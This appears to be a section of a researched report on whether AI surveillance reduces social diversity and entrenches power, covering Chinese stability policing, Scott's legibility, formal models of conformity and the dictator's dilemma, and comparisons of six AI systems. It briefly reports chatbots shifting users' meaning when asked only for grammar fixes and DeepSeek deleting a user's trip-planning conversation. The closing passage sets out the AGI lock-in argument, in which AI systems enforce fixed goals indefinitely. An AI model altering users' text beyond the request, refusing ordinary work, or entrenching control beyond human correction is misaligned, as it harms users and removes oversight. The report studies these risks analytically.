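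In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people without a chatbot. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it most. In a separate test on 86 older essays, models from three companies shifted the meaning in much the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

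The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else. What people express can therefore become less diverse even if they are not afraid and their private opinions have not changed, because they accept text that is good enough. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how this could build up as people adapt to a shared assistant and their writing shapes its later versions. Each person may become easier to understand while the population's language grows more uniform. A user in Beijing who switches to a foreign chatbot may escape the political restrictions, but will probably still get the same uniform writing as its other users.

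## Why optimising for stability can reduce diversity

Chatbots make people's writing more alike, although nobody intends it. A government that only wants to avoid unrest can similarly make people's behaviour more alike, even if it isn't hostile to any minority.

### How "fewer incidents" becomes a target

Officials cannot measure stability directly, so they count the things that disturb it, as Hefei did when it ranked its districts by petitions. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes how such counts affect the workers who patrol Chinese neighbourhoods. Many neighbourhoods grade these workers monthly on a ten-point scale, and the workers' pay and job security depend on the score. A worker loses one point for neglecting to visit people on the watchlist or to record patrols, and two to five points if residents' complaints turn into collective action.

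If tenants are angry about broken heating, a worker gets the same score whether she gets the landlord to repair it, warns the tenants about the consequences of complaining, or closely watches whoever seems likely to organise them. Guo found that the workers reassure some residents and threaten others. Having more of these workers in an area made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but having more cameras did not.

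The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a general form of this problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of complaints is a fair guide to how content residents are as long as nobody gains by lowering it. Once wages depend on that number, a low count may only mean that the workers are good at keeping people quiet.

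Goodhart's law predicts that numbers used as targets will become misleading, but not that society will become uniform. A district could meet its target by falsifying its records, without changing how its residents live. Diversity falls if officials decide that the easiest way to meet the target is to pressure people who seem different.

### Why harmless differences count as risk

On 11 November 2024, a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, and killed at least 35 of them. Police said he was unhappy with his divorce settlement. *Going Xianzhong Mode* (Thornton, 2025) describes how local governments responded. The authorities in Zhuhai called for screening people with "four no's", meaning no spouse, no child, no job or stable income, and no property. They also wanted to find people with "five losses", which include failed investments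 and bad relationships.

One street office in Suzhou sent out 3,800 officials, police and grid workers, who registered 81,000 residents and found 83 people with "five losses". They listed 48 of the 83 because of failed investments. At the same rate, China would have about 1.4 million such people. Thornton cites a count of 17 mass attacks in 2024, the highest on record. Even if every attacker had been listed, more than 80,000 other people would have been listed for each attacker.

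Most of this screening was done door to door, without AI. But the city of Nanchang had already linked a similar list to its cameras in 2023. It coded people with "five losses" orange. It coded people red if they had serious criminal records, had caused trouble or had missed compulsory supervision visits, and the camera network scanned their faces every half hour. One police station later reported "zero trouble" from the people on its list, but this doesn't show that the surveillance prevented any, because they may never have intended any.

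Officials who screen for unmarried men without property are partly copying the profile of the last attacker. There is also a statistical reason to be suspicious of unusual people. Suppose a city has 20,000 people living in ordinary families and 20 living in a commune, and neither group caused an incident last year. This is strong evidence that the families are harmless but weak evidence that the commune is, because even if each member had a 14% chance of causing an incident in a given year, the commune would still have no incidents in about one year out of 20. An official who must avoid incidents above all else therefore has a reason to watch the commune simply because it is too small for its record to show that it is safe.

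Software can have the same bias. Anomaly detection, a common technique in fraud and security work, scores people by how far their behaviour departs from the usual pattern. The Xinjiang platform's rule about unusually high electricity use works this way. The rule flags rare behaviour, and a person then has to determine whether it is dangerous.

Treating these people as threats could even make attacks more likely. Thornton cites a Chinese analysis of 20 indiscriminate killings, which found that the killers had typically been shut out of work, welfare or close relationships. Officials who publicly label such people dangerous may isolate them further. This is plausible, but a study of killers alone cannot show how much exclusion raises the risk, since millions of excluded people never attack anyone.

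### Scott's account of legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott used the term legibility for making a society simple enough for a state to record and administer. In his essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he gives the example of a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and the state calls it Route 77. The local names work well for locals, but several other towns nearby have their own Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher from elsewhere could send help to the wrong place.

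Permanent surnames have a similar history. When Florence tried to record its population for tax and military service in 1427, about a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside. Some people in the remotest parts of Tuscany acquired family names only in the seventeenth century. Scott treats the spread of surnames as a measure of how far the state could reach.

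Recording people can also change how they live. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them from the street and they were a good guide to a house's size. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott writes that their health suffered for more than a century. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because windows became a worse guide to size once the state taxed them.

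Scott's main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much money a forest would yield each year, so they recorded timber and firewood in their tables and left out nearly everything else, including the plants that villagers used for food, fodder and medicine. Foresters then replanted the forests to fit the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. For almost a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. But they were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and without undergrowth and the animals that lived in it, the soil gradually wore out.

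AI weakens one part of this argument. Earlier states needed surnames and route numbers because clerks could not cope with local variety. Software often can, so a state may be able to track people without first making them alike. For example, language models for Uyghur and Tibetan would let officials monitor what people write without replacing those languages with Mandarin. China is developing these models while also promoting Mandarin, which suggests that it wants a common language for reasons beyond ease of administration.

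The other part of Scott's argument still applies, because officials tend to act on simple categories even when they have detailed data. Nanchang could collect a lot of information about a resident, but its police sorted people into four colours. Someone who wants to be classed as green has to think about what the police count, just as the French peasant had to think about windows.

### Helbing's "diversity collapse"

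In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), Dirk Helbing, a researcher at ETH Zurich, imagines leaders who want society to run like a perfect machine. They use a very capable computer to find the best solution to a problem, then impose it through punishment, manipulation or both. He expects this to work poorly and only briefly, because modern societies are too complex. The leaders may then take drastic measures. Minorities, "who are often seen to produce 'unnecessary complexity'", would probably come under pressure, and in the end many people would behave similarly, an outcome he calls a "diversity collapse".

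He compares the result to an ecosystem that has lost too many species. A society with less variety would be worse at innovating and at recovering from shocks, and he thinks such instability often ends in war. He also argues that people need room to make mistakes in order to discover anything, and that they lose that room if computers detect every small offence. As an example, he reproduces a fine of 40 Swiss francs that he received for speeding by 1 km/h in Zurich, and says he wasn't the driver.

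Helbing argues by analogy and offers no data on a society that collapsed in this way. The early steps are easy to recognise in Xinjiang, where the pursuit of security went together with pressure on Uyghur language and worship. The later steps are more doubtful, because Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts led Chinese face recognition firms to develop more software, so repression doesn't stop every kind of innovation. The comparison with species is also limited, since people who have hidden a belief for ten years can express it again, while an extinct species can't return.

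### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers can show how flagging unusual people might reduce diversity, and under what conditions.

Take a trait that varies from person to person, such as how religious people are, and suppose that it follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a smaller variance means a more uniform population. A system flags everyone more than two standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which is 4.6% of people. They all give in completely and move to the mean. They then add nothing to the variance, so what remains comes from everyone else:

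*V* = [2Φ(*c*) − 1] − 2*c*φ(*c*)

Here *c* is the cut-off, φ(*c*) is the height of the normal curve at that point, and Φ(*c*) is the share of people below it. With *c* = 2, this gives 0.9545 − 0.2160, or about 0.74. The variance has fallen by 26%, although fewer than one person in 20 has changed. This is because variance is calculated from squared distances from the mean, which gives the most weight to the people furthest from it.

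If the cut-off stays at 2, nothing more happens, because nobody is left beyond it. But suppose officials reset it to two standard deviations of the new, narrower population, and then do so again:

| Round | Cut-off | People newly flagged | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 4.0% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 3.5% | 0.51 |

After five rounds, the variance has fallen to 0.37 and nearly a fifth of the population has conformed. Someone the system did not flag in the first round can be an outlier by the third without having changed.

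Real systems can resemble either version. A list of forbidden apps is a fixed cut-off until someone adds to it. Hefei's plan to call in officials from its two worst districts every month works more like a moving cut-off, because two districts will always rank worst, however few petitions they have. An anomaly detector retrained each year on the latest data would also shift the range of behaviour it classifies as normal.

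The results depend heavily on how people respond. If flagged people move only just inside the first cut-off, the variance falls to 0.92 instead of 0.74. If they hide the trait without changing it, as in preference falsification, the variance of what they express falls to 0.74 while private variance stays at 1. The model also has no source of new differences. In a real society, children disagree with their parents and newcomers bring other customs, so the variance would not keep shrinking unless the pressure removed differences faster than they arose.

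The model has only one trait, so it understates how many people a system could flag. If a system checked ten unrelated traits with the same cut-off, it would flag 37% of people for at least one of them. Most people are unusual in some way, so a system that collects more kinds of data can flag a large part of the population.

People can also refuse to conform. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models individuals who weigh the wish to speak against the fear of punishment, and an authority that adjusts its policy to reduce both dissent and the burden of punishing it. For any population, some policy makes everyone censor themselves completely. But an authority that starts out moderate and adapts step by step may never reach that policy if enough people keep dissenting despite punishment before the rules become severe, because their defiance makes each further step too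 burdensome.

### A model of sub-cultures

People may also lose what sets their group apart even when no one punishes them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They simulated 1,000 people, but got their main results on sub-cultures by solving the model's equations.

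In one version there are two groups whose circumstances favour opposite values, which the model represents as +1 and −1. Left to themselves, the groups settle at those values. Now the developer gives every assistant the same values, set at 0. Each assistant mixes these with what it has learned from its user, and the user's values drift towards the mixture. The first group ends up at

*v* = *w* / (*w* + *a* + 2*s*)

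and the second at −*v*. Here *w* is how strongly people learn from their own circumstances, *a* is the pull of the developer's values, and *s* is the pull of other people. With *w* and *a* both at 0.05 and no social influence, *v* is 0.5, so the distance between the groups halves. If *s* is also 0.05, *v* falls to 0.25. If *a* and *s* are both zero, the groups stay as far apart as they began, even though everybody uses an assistant.

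The equations pull everyone towards one fixed point, so the groups can only move closer together. The model shows how far they would move for a given strength of pull, but nobody measured how strongly real assistants change their users' values. The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that nobody reacts against it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge many such simplifications. In one extension, where people ignore anyone whose values are too far from their own, separate clusters can survive.

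The model describes assistants, but the same algebra could describe a government that uses surveillance to pull everyone towards one official standard. People have more reason to resist a police officer than a helpful assistant, though, so the assumption that nobody resists would be harder to defend.

### What order can protect

Minorities may need a strong state because the people who threaten them are often their neighbours. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort nine black students past hostile crowds into a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. Without that protection, the school would have been less diverse.

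In his 2010 reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state that cannot see its society cannot help curb "roving bandits or local notables". He accepted that a state with a clear view of its citizens may itself become the danger. The same records can be used to protect people or to harm them. Amsterdam discovered that its welfare model was unfair to some groups by comparing their results, but a hostile government could use a register of who belongs to a minority to find them.

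Cameras can make people safer too. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more cameras had significantly steeper falls in crime, especially in crimes committed in public view. Since police may install cameras where crime is already rising, the economists used the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers to isolate the effect. A city with a camera factory is likely to buy more cameras whatever its crime rate. The method fails if such cities were becoming safer for some other reason, such as faster economic growth, but it is much better than simply comparing crime in cities with more and fewer cameras.

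Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373, which they consider very good value. People in cities with more surveillance also felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. The calculation does not include any harm to people who stopped doing lawful things because of the cameras.

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) compared road junctions in a large Chinese city as it installed cameras at different times. Accidents fell significantly near cameras that used machine learning to detect many kinds of violation, and the improvement lasted. These cameras presumably made driving more uniform, which is what most people want from traffic rules. A narrow target like fewer collisions leaves people free to differ in almost everything else. A target of "fewer incidents" can restrict much more of what people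 do, because strikes and prayer meetings can count as incidents as well as stabbings.

Cameras increase some people's sense of safety more than others'. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, matched 22,572 police contracts for surveillance equipment with a national survey of 11,411 city residents from 2016 and 2018. Where police had spent more per person on this equipment, locals felt safer and were less afraid of burglary and of walking alone at night. Migrants (people who had moved to the city from elsewhere) did not feel safer on average. The only migrants who felt safer were those with close friends in the city or neighbours they trusted.

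The effect was very small even for locals. By the study's main estimate, doubling the spending per person raised their sense of safety by about 0.014 points on a four-point scale. The difference between locals and migrants was only weakly significant. Liang and colleagues suggest that newcomers know less about local surveillance and feel less included in the city, so they find cameras less reassuring. Most migrants in Chinese cities are not ethnic minorities, but the result is a reason to doubt that people on the margins of a community benefit from its cameras as much as everyone else.

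More intrusive policing may make people feel less safe. Thornton cites a 2018 national survey in which "zero distance" policing, which brings officers and volunteers close to people's daily lives, was associated with lower opinions of the police and, for some people, a weaker sense of safety. Both findings could be true, since people can walk past a camera at a crossroads without having to interact with anyone, while a neighbourhood volunteer may knock on their door and ask about their divorce.

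### The missing measurements

None of these studies measured diversity, so they don't show whether a city where crime fell still had as many languages, congregations and opinions as before.

To link changes in group life to surveillance, researchers would need several years of figures, such as the number of pupils taught in minority languages, from places that received surveillance at different times. Counting registered clubs would not be enough to measure independent associations, because a club can stay on the register after the ruling party has taken over its leadership.

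Diversity of opinion is even harder to measure. Surveys usually report averages, and an average can stay the same while views at both extremes disappear, as in the model above. Researchers would have to compare the spread of answers before and after surveillance began. They would also need to separate private opinions from expressed ones. One way to do this is a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them see a list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows roughly what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing who they are.

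A researcher could match such surveys with police contracts, as Liang and colleagues did for feelings of safety. But the method depends on people believing that nobody can trace their answers, and it is hardest to convince them of this where surveillance is heaviest.

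## Whether AI concentrates power and makes it permanent

The last claim in the chain is that AI surveillance moves power towards the people who run it. Many dictators had almost unlimited legal power long before AI existed. AI might change how much a dictator can do without other people's cooperation.

### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs police to make arrests, clerks to keep files and informers to supply names, and any of them can refuse, leak or change sides. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu was jeered in December 1989 by a crowd that party officials had assembled for his speech in Bucharest. The army turned against him the next day, and within four days of the speech he and his wife were dead.

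AI could concentrate power by letting a ruler manage with fewer of these people. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Dario Amodei's view that autocracies are currently limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders". Amodei argues that there is a limit to how much most people will harm others, and that AI-enabled autocracies would not have that limit. In the same interview, the political scientist Molly Roberts makes the more modest point that officials' goals often differ from those of the government that employs them, and that a machine might do the job without an agenda of its own. The Xinjiang official who faked his checks because he had too many alerts is an example of the problem she describes.

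A smaller staff also makes secrets easier to keep. Suppose each person who knows of a plan has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 63% if 100 people know, and about 10% if ten do.

But each member of a small staff matters more. One policeman among thousands can refuse an order without much effect, while one of ten engineers who run a national system could disable it or sell access to it. So a ruler with AI could need fewer people and still depend on them.

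How much AI reduces the need for enforcers also depends on the task. Cancelling a train ticket takes one instruction to a computer, but clearing a square still takes people willing to use force, as it did in Iran in January 2026. Chinese police continued to hire officers after buying face recognition, though fewer than before.

### The people behind China's cameras

The main evidence against the argument comes from *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei's book about how the Chinese party-state watches its people. Pei worked largely from yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements. The yearbooks sometimes disclose how many people the authorities watch and who watches them.

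Pei concludes that China's surveillance system depends mainly on labour and organisation. The party's political-legal committees, which exist at every level of government, divide the work among police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, so the secret police can stay small. In *'The Sentinel State'*, an interview with Kuo, Pei estimated that the police ministry's domestic security bureau has about 100,000 agents. China would need 8.4 million to match the Stasi's share of the population.

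Informants make up much of the difference. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that the most ordinary kind, the *xinxiyuan*, probably number between 9.8 and 15.4 million, or roughly 1% of the population. Most are unpaid, but the party can recruit them because it controls so many jobs and opportunities, and because people fear what might happen if they refuse.

*Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) reports that only about 3% of the information from these informants concerns "enemy intelligence", such as the plans of a dissident or a member of Falun Gong. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society and where trouble might start. Police also run their own spies. A police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of those spies infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as stations and libraries, and the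 other half report whatever they hear.

Watching someone closely takes a lot of people. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five to one person. Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are on the two main watchlists. Giving each of them a team would take 36 to 64 million watchers, so the authorities can do this only for a few. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it pushed another 1% of the population into protest or other anti-government activity.

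Money is also a problem, because local governments pay about 85% of China's domestic security costs and many are short of funds. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on stability maintenance in 2019, more than its official military spending of 1,189.9 billion. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, says it is still unclear whether AI has significantly reduced this spending. Pei expects equipment to suffer first in a downturn, partly because China is dusty and face recognition cameras need constant cleaning.

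Pei's figures are rough because he has to extrapolate from the places that disclose something, and a county that lists its informants among its achievements has a reason to exaggerate their number. He also acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are classified. So it is easier to show that informants matter than that they matter more than the software.

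In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) accepts much of this account but expects the balance to change. Until recently, he writes, the technology could watch people and block their access to services, but only a person could knock on a door. Chinese police are now adding drones, driverless vehicles and robots. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a successor to its city brain that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang for trials.

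Weber imagines an officer telling such a system to make sure a protest does not happen again. Software agents would identify everyone who had attended, bar them from public transport for two days, restrict where their cars could go and send their friends warnings to keep away. When he wrote, however, people still set the goals and approved crucial decisions in both cities. Police robots, which Chinese police called "digital assistants, not digital deciders", could report suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone.

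Pei and Weber therefore disagree more about how long present practice will last than about what it is. Chinese leaders also have a political reason to keep the human system, even if machines could replace it. Weber notes Pei's argument that the party divides surveillance among rival agencies partly so that none becomes strong enough to threaten the leadership. A single national AI system would be more efficient, but whoever ran it would be very hard to keep in check.

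### Six systems in six countries

Concentration can also happen in a democracy if officials acquire powers that courts and parliaments can't effectively supervise. Sania and colleagues compared six systems to examine how this might happen. They chose systems that use AI, operate under different kinds of government and have enough public information available in English to study. Five appeared earlier in this report: Flock's number-plate cameras, Britain's face recognition vans, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, Moscow's Sfera and Xinjiang's IJOP. The sixth is Lavender, an Israeli military system that identified suspected militants in Gaza and recommended them as targets.

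Their sources, most of which they gathered in July and August 2025, included leaked screenshots, court testimony, audits, contracts and news investigations. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to its present state. At each stage they looked for features that enabled any of six characteristics of authoritarian governance drawn from earlier research.

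| Characteristic | Meaning | An example from the study | Feature that enabled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive controls force and other means of compulsion | Lavender marked people for attack with an error rate of about 10% | Connection to lethal military systems |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight is weak or missing | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence agencies from its limits | A gap in regulation |
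| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist but have little effect | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a Lavender target was male | No means of enforcing the rules |
| Information control | The state dominates channels of information, including through surveillance | IJOP combines medical, location and phone data | Joining of many databases |
| Anticipatory repression | The state coerces people before they act | Moscow police detained past protesters before holidays | Reuse of a system built for another purpose |
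| Boundary control | Official categories exclude a group | Cameras connected to IJOP could label Uyghurs | Explicit ethnic labels |

The Israeli military says its analysts check each target against international law and internal rules, but investigative reporting describes checks that lasted 20 seconds. If the reporting is right, human review did little to limit the system, because the reviewer had a quota to meet and almost no time.

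Sania and colleagues found the enabling features in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences between the two. For instance, the American, British, Russian and Chinese systems all combine large amounts of data. Three of the six systems followed a security crisis. By the time of the study, only Amsterdam had formally shut its system down. The Israeli military had reportedly stopped using Lavender, though nobody had confirmed it, and the other four systems were expanding.

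They also found that a system can escape oversight whether one authority controls it or no one is clearly in control. Few people outside the executive have the power to object to Sfera. Flock has thousands of customers who run their own cameras. Its private customers get no legal training, and the company cannot detect misuse by its users. A resident who thinks somebody has improperly tracked her car may not know whom to complain to, and no single decision could close the network.

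Fragmented surveillance systems create an accountability problem, but they don't necessarily concentrate power. Thousands of agencies can each search the data, which gives them power over drivers but not over one another. That could change quickly if a national government gained access to all the data, because the cameras and connections would already be in place.

The study shows less about regimes than its main finding suggests. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards appeared in the American and Israeli ones. The type of government may therefore matter, though six cases are too few to tell. None of the six comes from a country that Freedom House rates "partly free", the middle of its three categories, where Carrozza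 and colleagues think AI makes the most difference. Israel counts as a democracy in the comparison, but the people in Gaza whom Lavender scored could not vote in its elections.

The researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. They recorded whether a feature was present, not how much harm it did, so a biased pilot project in Amsterdam appears in the same table as a system that helped to fill internment camps. Relying on public sources probably skews the sample, because journalists investigate systems that have gone wrong, and a well-run system may attract no leaks or lawsuits. Information about oversight was especially scarce for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems, and although secrecy makes strong oversight unlikely, it also prevents anyone from checking whether it exists.

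### What officials and citizens hide

A surveillance system is less useful to a ruler if it misinforms him. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn centralized information collection from a dictatorship's main handicap into its decisive advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, objects that officials will distort any number that affects their careers, and that machine learning can't fix this political problem.

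The distortion can go either way. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials may suppress alerts when the centre demands stability, and may inflate threats to look diligent when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the software have a reason to play down its errors. A leader then receives a risk map that looks precise but reflects what his subordinates wanted him to see.

Weber thinks technology can get around these officials, whose hopes of promotion give them a reason to hide bad news. Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei have begun sharing surveillance data across their borders, which could let senior leaders see a riot that a mayor would rather not report. Information from Tibet, by contrast, still passed through layers of bureaucrats when he wrote. He is probably right about events that cameras can record. But leaders can't tell from a picture of a crowd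 why people are angry, and local officials still maintain much of the equipment, so they could leave a camera broken to avoid recording something they want to hide.

Better information could also deprive the leadership of an excuse. Weber notes that China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these deflect anger from the central government. If people believe that Beijing sees everything, they may ask why it doesn't act on those complaints.

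Citizens also hide their views, which leaves gaps in the data used to train censorship models. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more people fear punishment, the less forbidden speech they write, so a model has fewer examples of what it most needs to recognise. In a crisis, people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves, and many of these are new to the model.

Yang tested how repression affects AI censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more censored Weibo posts made almost no difference to its accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. Farrell describes this as authoritarian governments' hidden dependency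 on information from freer countries.

This remedy is limited because people in China use allusions that rarely appear on foreign platforms. Law reports that in studies of this kind the added data do not fully make up for the bias. He advises Chinese speakers abroad to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect new coded phrases from their posts.

Censorship can also change what a model learns about ordinary words. In an earlier study with Molly Roberts, Yang (2021) compared models trained on a censored Chinese encyclopedia with models trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The models turned each word into a list of numbers based on the words around it. The two encyclopedias produced different associations for words about democracy, freedom and collective action. A program built on the censored encyclopedia could therefore misjudge how people feel about these subjects.

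Restrictions on chatbots may hinder officials too. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that she was using DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the program deleted all of it, including the ticket details. Roberts said DeepSeek had refused some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A security agency could presumably get a version without these restrictions, so the restrictions are a bigger nuisance for ordinary users than for the police.

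The data problem is well supported for the kind of censorship Yang tested, but it may be smaller for newer systems. Large language models learn from text written all over the world, so they start with much of the material he had to add. The problem also matters little for face recognition, because people can't easily keep their faces off cameras the way they can keep their opinions off Weibo.

### When better information helps a dictator

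Even accurate information does not always help a ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of the "dictator's dilemma", a term from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether he is popular. They both see how the public behaves. People always cheer a popular ruler, but frightened people may cheer an unpopular one too. After seeing a cheering crowd, both sides estimate the chance that he is really popular as

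*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Here *p* is the chance, judged before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, and *q* is the chance that people cheer him if he is unpopular. Repression raises *q*, so cheering is weaker evidence that he is popular. But repression also gives him a larger security force that he can mobilise more cheaply.

The opposition challenges him if 1 − *P* is greater than *k*, the cost of trying when winning power is worth 1. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. Mobilising always saves him, but it leaves him with only *m*, the value of power minus the cost of the operation. He therefore mobilises against a likely challenge if *m* is greater than *P*. With *p* at 0.4, *k* at 0.3 and invented values for the rest, three rulers who all hear cheering might fare like this:

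| Repression | *q* | *P* | *m* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 77% | 0.2 | The opposition believes the cheering and stays at home |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 53% | 0.4 | The ruler gambles on being popular, the opposition challenges him, and he falls 47% of the time |
| High | 0.9 | 43% | 0.7 | The ruler mobilises and survives, perhaps at needless expense |

So Wintrobe's conclusion is only partly right. Moderate repression can leave a ruler more exposed than low repression does, but a very repressive ruler can ignore public opinion and rely on force. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceaușescu in the middle row.

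Managed elections can help such a ruler, because an election he might lose makes a victory believable. In the moderate case, the best election design raises his chance of survival from 53% to 75%. With that design, he always wins if he is popular and rigs the result just under half the time if he isn't. If he rigged it more often, the opposition would stop believing his victories and would challenge him even after he won.

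The model does not include AI, but it suggests what rulers could gain from it. A ruler who secretly learned his true popularity could mobilise only when he was unpopular, and would never fall. This is also the information that frightened people are least likely to reveal. If AI only made police operations cheaper, it would raise *m* instead. The ruler could afford to mobilise more often, but he still would not know what people thought.

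Gilli and Li (2021) show in another formal model that a dictator may govern worse as the people who keep him in power learn more about him. While they are unsure what kind of leader he is, he has a reason to behave well to protect his reputation. Once they know, good behaviour no longer changes their opinion. This result concerns how well a dictator governs, not how long he stays in power, but it is another reason not to assume that more information makes an autocracy work better.

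### How autocrats have lost power

A ruler can become more powerful and still lose office, so concentrated power isn't necessarily permanent. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

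These figures concern leaders, and an autocracy often survives when its leader falls. But they suggest that a system for watching protesters addresses only a minority of the threats leaders face. Pei similarly thinks that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping in China.

AI could make coups harder to organise, but it could also make them easier to carry out. Plotters have to meet, talk and find out whom they can trust, and software that analyses officers' calls and movements might detect this. But the people who run the software could be plotters themselves. In August 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, helped to lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. It collapsed within days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI enforcers that obeyed every order would have removed that obstacle.

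A split among leaders is harder for software to prevent. Senior politicians may openly disagree about a war or a failing economy, and the ruler still has to decide whether dismissing them is too risky. Surveillance can give him material to blackmail them, but it can also frighten them into acting against him first.

Face recognition may prevent some local protests, but large uprisings can spread before anyone knows what to look for. Pei says the White Paper protests caught Beijing by surprise partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions. AI could shorten this kind of delay because automated systems can run all week.

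But authorities can see a crowd and still not know what to do about it. Weber describes how, in 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them to eat dumplings. The authorities could watch the rides with cameras and drones for weeks, yet the size of the rides still shocked them. The students waved national flags and had broken no obvious political rule.

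Surveillance cannot stop a leader from dying, but the regime usually survives the leader's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Domestic surveillance would not do much against a foreign army either, although AI weapons might.

### The argument for lock-in

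Lock-in would mean that none of these routes still worked. The economist Bryan Caplan set out the best-known version of this fear in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before the recent advances in AI. He asked why the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century had not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Chinese regimes survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, which fits Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding, but they became less totalitarian because the leaders' successors no longer wanted to rule in the same way.

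Caplan concluded that succession was a totalitarian state's main weakness, and that technology might remove it. Better surveillance could expose potential reformers before they rose to the top. Drugs or genetic selection could make people more docile, and longer lives could postpone succession. He also thought that free countries undermine totalitarian ones by showing people a better way to live, so a single world government would be especially dangerous.

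He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These guesses show that his fear depended much more on the disappearance of rival countries than on surveillance within one of them.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could last for millions of years if it had enough power to defeat any rival. AGI means AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, and correct any copy that changed. The AGI systems could then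 interpret those goals in new situations and enforce them.

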